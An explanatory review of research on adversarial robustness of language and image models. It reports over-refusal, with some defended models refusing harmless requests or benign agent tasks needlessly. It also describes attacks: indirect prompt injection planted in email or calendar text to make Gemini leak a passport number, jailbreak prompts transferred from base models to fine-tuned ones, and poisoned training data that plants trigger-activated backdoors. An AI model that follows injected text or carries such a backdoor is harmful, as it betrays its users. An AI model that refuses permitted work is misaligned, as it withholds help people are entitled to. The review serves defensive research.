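Training a language model against inputs it could never receive can also help it resist real attacks, though the reason isn't obvious. Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation, using a simplified model that can be solved mathematically.

Each prompt in their model contains N worked examples and a query. An example is an input vector with its label, and the label is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The weights of this sum change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples, which is a form of *in-context learning*. The model is a linear transformer, meaning a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step. A matrix W first turns each input into an embedding. In training, the attacker may shift every example's embedding by up to ε. In testing, the attacker instead shifts the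 original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the expected worst-case error in testing is at most

```
O(  (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴  /  ( σ_min⁴ + ε⁴ )  )  +  O(1)
```

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Because ε is in the denominator, training against larger embedding changes lowers the limit on the damage that changed *inputs* can do. Intuitively, W turns a small change in the input into a limited change in the embedding, which training may already have covered.

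The formula also favours even stretching. With ε = 1, if W stretches two directions by a factor of 1 each, the fraction is 2/2 = 1. If W stretches one by a factor of 2 and the other by a factor of 0.5, the fraction is 16.06/1.06, or about 15.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, the weights start from a special pattern, the embedding has no more dimensions than the input, and training minimises an upper bound on the real loss. The O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows, so the result can't show that the error becomes small. More importantly, the inputs are continuous vectors, so the attacker in the theory never has to choose between words. The theorem helps explain why the method works, but it can't predict how well a particular chatbot will resist a particular prompt.

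Fu and Wang tested the practical implication by adding a penalty for uneven singular values and evaluating six real models against six jailbreak methods. On Vicuna 7B, the preference rate rose from 37% with ordinary continuous training to 65% with the penalty, but most attacks succeeded slightly more often. On Llama 2 7B, all six attacks succeeded less often, and the preference rate fell by two points. On their Llama 3 model, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%, with no consistent gain in robustness.

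These results only weakly support the theory. The version with the penalty also gave the safety term a fifth of the weight, which by itself could explain why some models kept more of their abilities. Changing the size of the penalty had no consistent effect. The main comparison kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so it didn't test the theorem's central claim that a larger ε helps.

### Latent adversarial training

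Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a set of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them to the next. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g is the part after it, the objective is

```
min over θ  max over δ  of   L( g(f(x) + δ), safe reply )  −  L( g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply )
```

L is again the loss. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the safe reply unlikely and the harmful one likely. Training then adjusts the weights to make the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely, with δ still in place.

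Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They attacked the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, limited the length of δ to 6, and searched for δ with sixteen steps of PGD. They then took four training steps against the attacked activations before searching again, for 500 steps in all. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, which saves memory. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier work on refusals used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. Its own method replaces them with 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a specific harm.

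*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that activations represent broad concepts more abstractly than words do, so a correction at that level could last longer and cover more wordings. For the same reason, the method is a candidate for removing behaviours that nobody knows how to trigger, including backdoors.

Assogba and colleagues compared their own defence with it. Their safety score is highest when jailbreaks get nothing harmful out of the model. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

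| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 |

The safest model in the table barely writes coherent replies, while Qwen lost little of its ability but gained the least safety. The training seems to have used a single attack strength that was too high for some models and too low for others. The table is therefore better evidence that the method needs tuning for each model than that it always harms models this much.

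### Covering more kinds of harmful behaviour

A better-tuned version can still fail, though less visibly. In the usual set-up, δ pushes the model towards one fixed harmful reply, typically plain compliance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, point out that real jailbreaks also get models to misbehave while playing a role, writing code or answering in another language. A model trained only to resist plain compliance may not resist these jailbreaks.

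Their alternative, published in October 2026, finds attacks without specifying a harmful reply. It adds a set of directions to the activations at an early layer, one at a time, and measures how each shifts the activations at a deeper layer, averaged over many harmful requests. The shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the attack adjusts the directions to maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is large when the shifts are big, consistent across requests and different for each direction. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

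Chen, Wang and colleagues compared this method with four earlier ones on three models and seven kinds of jailbreak. The new method had the lowest harmfulness score in 20 of the 21 cases. The biggest difference was on an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen2.5 7B, the earlier methods reduced the harmfulness score for this attack from 23 to between 19 and 20, while the new one reduced it to 6.

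They also trained with only the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, and the model was as robust as with the full set. They take this as proof that the variety of the directions matters, rather than their number. That seems likely, but they did not test 64 similar directions for comparison. They acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations explores only the model's immediate surroundings, so the search could miss a jailbreak that works in some other way.

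All five methods made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B refused 10% of these originally, 38% after standard latent training, and 20% after the new method. Its average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell only slightly, from 63.9 to 61.9 after standard latent training and 63.1 after the new method. A developer who looked only at those tests would miss the increase in refusals, which users with legitimate questions about medicines or security would notice.

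### Gemini and hidden instructions

Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 is unusually detailed for a commercial model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who plants text in an email or calendar entry so that Gemini, when the user asks for a summary, will send the attacker private information such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text has to work for many users.

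To build training data for Gemini, Google first generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. It then ran automated attacks to find injections that worked on the model, and used those to generate thousands more. Finally, it generated replies to each case with a warning added to the prompt, and kept only those that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. Google fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

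The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often an attacker who could adapt to each model obtained a passport number in unseen conversations, using the best injected text.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, seeing only replies | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Repeated rewriting, seeing probabilities | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
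| Adding random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Gemini 2.5 became very good at ignoring gibberish but was much weaker against well-written text, especially with a tool it hadn't trained on. Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

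The study does not compare Gemini 2.5 with a version that had no adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in much more than this training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made some of the well-written attacks work better. The training may have helped more or less than the table suggests. The lack of a control also weakens their claim that the training caused no noticeable loss of ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard at its launch, but nobody outside Google knows what it would have scored without the training.

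A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, is much simpler than adversarial training and did better in the hardest case. It cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With Gemini 2.5 and the warning together, the rate was 6.2%. Such a warning isn't always practical, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should be one layer of defence among several.

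### What developers report about newer models

An update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) counts new forms of adversarial training among the year's advances in making models resistant to misuse. Developers publish little about how much adversarial training contributes. Chen, Peng and colleagues note that the large-scale training recipes for resisting prompt injection remain proprietary. They cite the example of OpenAI's GPT-Red, a system from July 2026 that generates attacks through self-play.

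They also ran their adaptive attack on some commercial models, with 800 attempts on each of 80 agent tasks. It succeeded on 11.3% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 8.8% against their own Qwen model. In a similar test on other tasks, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was 14.3%. So a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily safer, even if its developer has used adversarial training before. GPT-5.5 combines several undisclosed defences, so it is impossible to tell how much of its resistance comes from training.

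Developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, don't separate the two either. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent. Injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model. Better training may explain part of the drop, but the article doesn't credit any particular method. For a company building on the model, the gap between 31.5% and 0.5% may matter more than its cause, because an application without those safeguards loses most of the protection. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 card covers injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors to outside services. Gemini 2.5's results on old attacks show that testing only known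 attacks can make a model look more resistant than it is.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. But Chen, Peng and colleagues found that it completed only 70.0% of a benchmark of harmless tasks in which an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and the much smaller Qwen model completed 71.7% with no defence at all. Needless refusals accounted for much of Opus 5's shortfall. With the researchers' own defence, Qwen still completed 71.7%, so resistance to injection doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

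## What a fine-tuned model keeps of its base model's robustness and weaknesses

Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only a little, so the base model and the fine-tuned model compute their answers from largely the same *features*, the numbers that a network's earlier layers produce from an input and its last layers turn into an answer. A change to the input that shifts these features shifts both models' answers. A fine-tuned model may therefore inherit its base model's weaknesses to crafted inputs, as well as any robustness the base model gained from adversarial training.

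### Why an attack on one model works on another

If an attacker adds a small change δ to an input x, the downstream model's loss changes by roughly

```
L_down(x + δ) − L_down(x)  ≈  g_down · δ
```

Here g_down is the gradient of the downstream loss with respect to the input, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the attacker has only the base model and may make a change of length ε. The change that raises the base model's loss fastest points along that model's own gradient, g_base. Putting it into the formula gives

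```
rise in downstream loss  ≈  ε · ‖g_down‖ · cos(g_base, g_down)
```

where ‖g_down‖ is the length of the downstream gradient. An attacker with the downstream weights could raise the loss by ε · ‖g_down‖. The cosine, which measures how closely two directions agree, is therefore the share of that damage an attacker can do with the base model alone.

Suppose an input has only two values, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the base model and (2, 2) for the downstream model. The dot product of the gradients is 8 and their lengths are 3.16 and 2.83, so their cosine is 8/8.94, or 0.89. An attacker who sees only the base model therefore gets 89% of the effect of an attack designed for the downstream model. An unrelated model with gradient (1, −2) has a cosine of only 0.14 with the base model, so the same change has 14% of the effect of one designed for that model. Under the ℓ∞ limit common for images,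 the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient. The base and downstream signs agree here, so the attack is as effective as one designed for the downstream model, but it slightly lowers the unrelated model's loss.

The two gradients tend to agree because of the shared features. By the chain rule,

```
g_base = Jᵀ v_base        g_down = Jᵀ v_down
```

J measures how each feature responds to each input value, and v how the loss responds to each feature. If the developer trains only a new last layer, J is the same in both models. The gradients can still differ, since one task may depend on fur texture and another on the shape of a car. But if the features respond far more strongly to some input changes than to others, those changes dominate both gradients, whatever the task. Fine-tuning all the weights also changes J, which can make the gradients less similar.

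The same reasoning explains how robustness could carry over. Suppose feature vectors have length 1 and the downstream loss rises by at most M for each unit of distance the features move. An attack that changes the features from z to z′ can then raise the loss by at most M · √(2 − 2cos(z, z′)). With M = 2, this limit is 0.4 at a cosine of 0.98 and 2.7 at a cosine of 0.12. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound, with a training loss that rewards stable features in place of the cosine. Stable features limit the damage to every task built on them, but a task can also be robust with unstable features if it doesn't depend on the ones that move.

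The derivation assumes small changes to continuous inputs, but an attack on a language model replaces whole words. For prompts, the derivation therefore gives a reason to expect that a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's robustness and weaknesses, but it can't be used to calculate how much.

### Image models with a common base

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public base models. They updated every weight in some classifiers and only one or three new final layers in others. They then tested each classifier on images altered to fool another classifier from the same base, in about 20,000 pairings.

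Borrowed attacks fooled classifiers with only new last layers nearly as well as attacks that used the classifiers' own weights did, but they were much less effective after full fine-tuning. Both results fit the derivation, since J stays fixed in the first case and changes in the second. Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used no classifier. It ran projected gradient descent on the base model to push an image's features away from their original values. This worked better than almost every attack made on a fine-tuned relative, so an attacker may need to know little beyond the base model.

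The study is less convincing about how serious this is. To represent an attacker without the base model, it used a search limited to ten queries per image, though according to the paper such searches usually need between a thousand and a hundred thousand. The attacks transferred from other models also all came from models with the same base as the target. Without attacks from unrelated bases as a control, the results can't show how much of the weakness is inherited and how much is common to image classifiers in general.

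Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, asked whether more fragile base models have more fragile descendants. They measured the share of accuracy that each of eight base models of the same size lost under attack on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They then measured the same loss in the descendants on other datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between the base models' losses and their descendants' losses, which is 1 if the models come in the same order both times and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

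| Attack | Only the last layer trained | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| One change that fits all images | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Across all attacks, the correlation was 0.93 when only the last layer was trained. Full fine-tuning seems to alter a model's weaknesses to changes tailored to one image but not its weaknesses to universal changes. This may be because a tailored change exploits the gradient at a single image, and a modest update can change that gradient's direction, while a universal change has to exploit how the features behave across thousands of images. But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the contrast needs to be tested on more models.

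The pattern didn't extend to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. Systems built on all eight base models lost about three quarters of their score under attack, even with the base weights frozen, and the base models' ranking on ImageNet didn't usefully predict the systems' robustness. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks mainly exploited the segmentation layers added on top. A developer can't assume that a robust base model protects a system whose most fragile part was added later.

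### Language models with a common base

For language models, the closest equivalent is a jailbreak prompt developed on a public model and used against a private model fine-tuned from it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets of instructions, code or mathematics. Their attacker has the public model's weights but can't inspect or query the fine-tuned model.

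They measured the *transfer success rate*, the share of attack prompts that work both on the model they were made on and on the target:

```
TSR = (prompts that succeed on the source AND on the target) / (all prompts)
```

This number combines the strength of the attack with the transfer itself. Suppose an attacker makes 100 prompts, of which 30 work on the base model and 24 of those also work on the fine-tuned one. The transfer success rate is 24%, although 80% of the working prompts transferred. If 90 had worked on the base model and 24 of them on the fine-tuned one, the rate would again be 24%, but only 27% would have transferred. An assessor who wants to know how much of a weakness survives should divide by the number that worked on the source. (Arakelyan and colleagues use the same name for something else, the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, whether or not they fooled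 the source. It includes images the target would have got wrong anyway.)

Prompts made with one standard method transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were made on its own base model than when they were made on unrelated models. The next table compares the success of prompts made on the base and prompts made on the fine-tuned model itself, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions.

| Base model | Made on the base | Made on the fine-tuned model |
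|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% |

An attacker with access only to the base model therefore succeeded between about a third and a little over half as often as one with full access. The subject of the fine-tuning made little difference. For Llama 2 7B, attacks developed on the base model succeeded 21% to 27% of the time across the five datasets, including 25% for mathematics problems.

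Another comparison suggests that prompts work better against descendants of the model they were made on. Prompts made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together succeeded in 40.2% of attempts against descendants of Llama 2 7B. Vicuna 7B is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. Against descendants of the other seven models, the success rate ranged from 0.6% to 21.8%.

Tan and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether a prompt would also work on a fine-tuned version of the model. The probe used only the base model's activations, and its training included no data from that fine-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. They conclude that the base model already contains the information about what will transfer. That would fit the shared-features account, but an accuracy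 of 75% means little without knowing how often prompts transferred. If only a quarter did, a probe that always predicted failure would also be right 75% of the time.

A stronger attack that used the probe's signal reached transfer success rates of 63% to 89%. With this attack, though, it mattered less whether the prompts were made on the target's own base model. Many prompts made on an unrelated base model still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on models fine-tuned from DeepSeek 7B than on those fine-tuned from Qwen 7B. The high rates therefore reflect both weaknesses inherited from the base model and weaknesses that models share more generally, so a developer who switched to an obscure base model would escape only part of the danger.

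Later processing did little to remove the weakness. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the stronger attack's success rate by 5 to 13 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Storing the weights at lower precision, as many companies do to save memory, changed that rate by a few points in either direction.

### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

A fully fine-tuned classifier can resist adversarial images made using its base model and still be easy to fool with a direct attack. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured robustness to direct attacks step by step while fine-tuning an image model in seven ways, for a total of 231 models.

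On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy on clean images rose to about 90% within a thousand steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning begins with a random last layer, which gets almost every image wrong with or without an attack, so both kinds of accuracy have to improve at first. The early rise in robustness is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model inherited it. The later fall is more informative. Li and colleagues attribute it to the model learning cues that help on the new task but are easy for an attacker to change, the same cues that adversarial training suppresses. A developer who stops fine-tuning early keeps more robustness but loses some accuracy on unattacked images.

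The fine-tuning method also matters, and the number of weights it updates doesn't fully explain the differences. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, updating only the bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its results) scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for updating all the weights and 0.06 for training only the last layer. On the harder task of distinguishing 200 bird species, adding small modules to the attention layers scored highest, at 0.15, compared with 0.09 for updating all the weights and 0.08 for training only the last layer.

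The paper also offers a small mathematical model in which updating more weights makes a classifier rely on weaker cues, but it contains a mistake. Updating every weight in this model doubles them all, which can't change a linear classifier's answers, yet the formula implies that 99% accuracy then needs cues only 71% as strong. The only support for the claim is therefore the paper's measurements, which don't depend on the formula.

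Li and colleagues started from a model with no adversarial training, so they could not measure how quickly fine-tuning reduces robustness that a developer deliberately trained in. They suggest studying adversarially trained models next.

### Adversarial training during fine-tuning

A downstream developer can apply adversarial training while fine-tuning, but most public base models were trained without it, and adversarial fine-tuning from such a model often works poorly. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested this with six such models on five tasks. At the common perturbation limit of 4/255, a ConvNeXt model trained to distinguish 100 types of aircraft classified only 7.6% of clean images correctly. At 8/255, its accuracy was 1.6%, little better than the 1% expected from guessing.

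In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first pass through the data. When a second model, Swin, was fine-tuned on attacked images for fifty passes, it made almost no progress on objects until about the tenth pass, on cars until the twenty-fifth, and on aircraft until after the thirtieth. The final result was worse when the delay was longer. Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong attacks distort the features the new task needs before the model has learned to use them.

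One remedy is to increase the strength of the attack gradually during fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes on clean images for the first 12 passes through the data, raises the attack strength steadily until pass 37, and then holds it at full strength. The gradual increase is essential because, in experiments, accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover when training switched directly from clean images to full-strength attacks.

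The table shows ConvNeXt's results at 4/255, with accuracy on clean images first and accuracy under attack second. The last two rows use a version that its developers had already trained adversarially.

| Base model and attack strength in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Objects | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base, full strength throughout | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary base, gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
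| Robust base, full strength throughout | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Robust base, gradual | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

The schedule restores clean accuracy on the hard tasks, but it doesn't make up for an ordinary base. With the better schedule for each, the ordinary base ends 24 points behind the robust one on attacked aircraft images and about 11 behind on attacked car images. Both were fine-tuned with adversarial training on the same data, so most of this gap probably comes from inherited robustness, though the bases may differ in other ways, such as the data their developers used. The robust base doesn't need a gradual start and loses robustness with one.

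These figures come from a ten-step attack, so stronger attacks would lower them. Ngnawé and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over all attack strengths from zero to the limit, on the grounds that real inputs are often clean or only slightly altered. With ordinary base models, the schedule improved this average in every case, including the 9 of 30 at 4/255 where it lowered accuracy at the full limit. Accuracy at the full limit still matters to anyone who expects determined attackers.

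### Robustness learned once for many tasks

If robustness could pass to new tasks without further adversarial training, the developer of a base model could do that training once for everyone who builds on it. Kumano (2026) proves in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that such transfer is possible in a simplified setting. An earlier result by Kumano and co-authors covered a single layer and a narrower kind of data, and bounded only the average margin by which the model resists an attack. The new result covers many layers and addresses the error rate itself.

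In this setting the model learns each new task in context, from clean examples in its prompt, and then has to classify an input that an attacker may have altered. Each input is a set of cues that follow a normal distribution with average strengths μ and variances Σ. Without an attacker, the best linear classifier gives the cues the weights Σ⁻¹μ. With one, the best weights are

```
(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ
```

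where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the size of the change the attacker can make.

For example, a strong but noisy cue might have average 2 and variance 1, and a weak but very regular one average 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are then 2 and 20, so each cue contributes 4 to the score on average. An attacker can cancel the average score of 8 by changing the weak cue by only 0.4, because its weight is so large. For an attacker who can make a change of length 1.02, τ is 1 and the weights become 1 and 0.2. The robust classifier relies mainly on the strong cue, and an attacker needs a change of about 2 to cancel its average score.

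Kumano shows that a transformer with enough layers, after adversarial training on many tasks, approaches the best robust classifier on tasks it has never seen. With suitable weights, its extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N clean examples. A transformer with standard training can't do this even with unlimited data, because it has learned to compute the wrong weighting. But the robust model is less accurate on clean inputs, a gap that more data doesn't close, and it needs more examples to come equally close to its optimum.

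The proof covers a narrower range of tasks than "unseen tasks" suggests. The cues have the same average strengths and variances in every task, and only their directions differ, so a new task is a rotated copy of the old ones. The transformer is also linear, and it adapts through its prompt without changing the adversarially trained weights, whereas fine-tuning changes them. The theorem shows that robustness *can* transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned chatbot would keep it.

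### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Language models provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning can remove a protection. A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and further training on ordinary data can undo this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

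The kind of data mattered more than its subject. Three datasets of general or coding instructions with helpful answers caused most of the increase in harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 0.7% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from these datasets, it answered 34% to 59% when only a small add-on to its weights was trained, and 54% to 84% when all its weights were trained. It stayed below 1.5% when the examples were mathematics problems or medical exam questions instead. One exception was OLMo 2 13B, where mathematics problems alone raised the rate by 23 to 35 percentage points.

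Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with the small add-on three times, changing only the random seed. Results typically differed by 5 points between repeats, and in one case by 26. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model and then retrains it on the same data can't assume that the old result still applies.

To find out what the fine-tuned models had lost, they also trained probes on the model before fine-tuning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. At the last word of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly, even in a model that answered 92% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the probes typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. The more a model's refusals had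 weakened, the closer together its internal representations of the two kinds of request had moved.

The models can apparently still recognize harmful requests but have become less likely to refuse them. This suggests that a repair should restore the link between recognition and refusal, and need not reteach the models what is harmful. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because a probe shows what information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it.

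*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier work, and the result fits one of them, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, a dataset that teaches the model to begin every answer helpfully would interfere with the effect of safety training. The paper also lists the explanations that safety depends on a small number of weights, that models drift back towards what they learned in their much larger pretraining, and that fine-tuning data does more harm when it resembles the safety data. All of these could be true at once.

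Researchers disagree about which data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on the same collection of mathematics problems made Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though this was the model that kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in the training recipe or the test requests could explain the conflicting results. Until someone resolves the conflict, having trained a model only on mathematics is a poor reason to skip a safety test.

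Models that take speech as input have the same problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* reports 2026 experiments in which fine-tuning three such models on harmless recordings raised the rate of unsafe responses from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers specially selected the recordings that produced that figure, so it is closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see.

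The base model's slight tendency to answer harmful requests becomes much stronger in the models fine-tuned from it, even though nobody attacked the base model or put anything harmful in the data. Filters that look for toxic training examples can't prevent this increase.

### Where to put the defence

The developer of the base model is in the best position to make it robust, since one effort can benefit every descendant. The ConvNeXt results support this for images. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a robust base with only a new last layer, trained on clean data, was far more robust than a model trained from scratch. The main obstacle is the extra computation. They quote an estimate that even an ordinary training run of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost up to $4.6 million. Adversarial training would also reduce clean accuracy for every user of the base, including those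 whom nobody is likely to attack. And the developer has to choose a threat model before knowing what the descendants will do.

Adversarial training downstream doesn't require that guess, because the developer of a bird classifier or a banking assistant knows which mistakes matter. With the gradual schedule, it works on an ordinary base model, at least for images. But each developer has to do the training separately, and the results on aircraft suggest that it recovers only part of the robustness a robust base would have provided. For a task that attackers are likely to target, the best combination in these experiments was adversarial training at both stages.

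For language models, adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data did little against the strongest attack Tan and colleagues tried. It lowered the attack's success rate from 69.6% to 66.6% on descendants of Llama 2 7B, and from 89.0% to 75.4% on those of DeepSeek 7B. Preserving refusals of plain harmful requests may be easier. *RefusalGuard* restricts how fine-tuning can change the features involved in refusal. In its tests, this kept far more of the original safety than ordinary fine-tuning did, with competitive scores in mathematics.

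An approach that takes much less computation is to add something private to the model, so that the version in use differs from the one an attacker can download. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten trained vectors to the input of DINOv2, a popular public image model, without changing its weights. Training took fewer than 200 steps and 1,600 images. For the largest version, accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose from 0.3% to 63.1%, with no loss on clean ones.

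Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker has the public model's weights, but they assume the added vectors are secret, and the attacker ignores them. The 63.1% therefore measures resistance to attacks designed against the base model. It isn't comparable with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained models, which are tested against an attacker who knows the whole model. If the vectors leaked, an attacker could use them when searching for adversarial inputs, and the figure would probably fall.

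Tan and colleagues propose a different kind of secret. Before fine-tuning, the developer privately reorders and rescales some of the base model's weights in a way that leaves all its answers unchanged. This cut the success rate of their strongest attack on descendants of Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 18.2%, a much larger reduction than any existing defence they tested achieved. It is hard to see why this works so well. Until fine-tuning begins, any prompt that works on the public model must also work on the rearranged one, because their answers are the same. The protection can only come from fine-tuning producing a different model from the rearranged weights than it would from the originals, and nothing guarantees that this will happen with other models or training settings. When they simulated an attacker who guesses at the secret, the best of ten guesses raised the success rate to 29.9% on average.

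Their attacker also can't query the fine-tuned model at all, whereas customers of a real service can send it thousands of questions. An attacker who can try prompts and see the replies has less need of the base model.

Liu and colleagues defend the base model with a separate network that cleans up each image before it reaches the model. They train this network with the stable-features loss from their theorem, without using the base model's weights. They also show that restoring attacked images pixel by pixel can fail, because even an almost perfect restoration may leave enough of a difference to fool the classifier. For the same reason, any test of such a filter needs an adaptive attack on the filter and the model together.

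## Poisoned training data and backdoors that survive later training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but in a poisoning attack someone deliberately places harmful examples in the training data, usually to create a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because developers pretrain on web text that they can't check by hand. Zhang, Rando and colleagues estimate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could control up to 0.27% of one public pretraining dataset.

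### How a few examples create a hidden condition

Each training step makes the model slightly more likely to produce the text it has just seen, given what came before. If a few hundred examples contain the same unusual phrase (the trigger) followed by the same behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger. Billions of other examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, but they do little to change what it does when the trigger appears, because none of them contains it.

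Ordinary tests miss the backdoor too, because they don't contain the trigger. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard benchmarks.

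An approximate guess at the trigger doesn't help much in finding a backdoor. One Llama 3.1 8B model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on 93% of requests that contained a similar-looking phrase, and on all requests that contained neither.

### A near-constant number of documents

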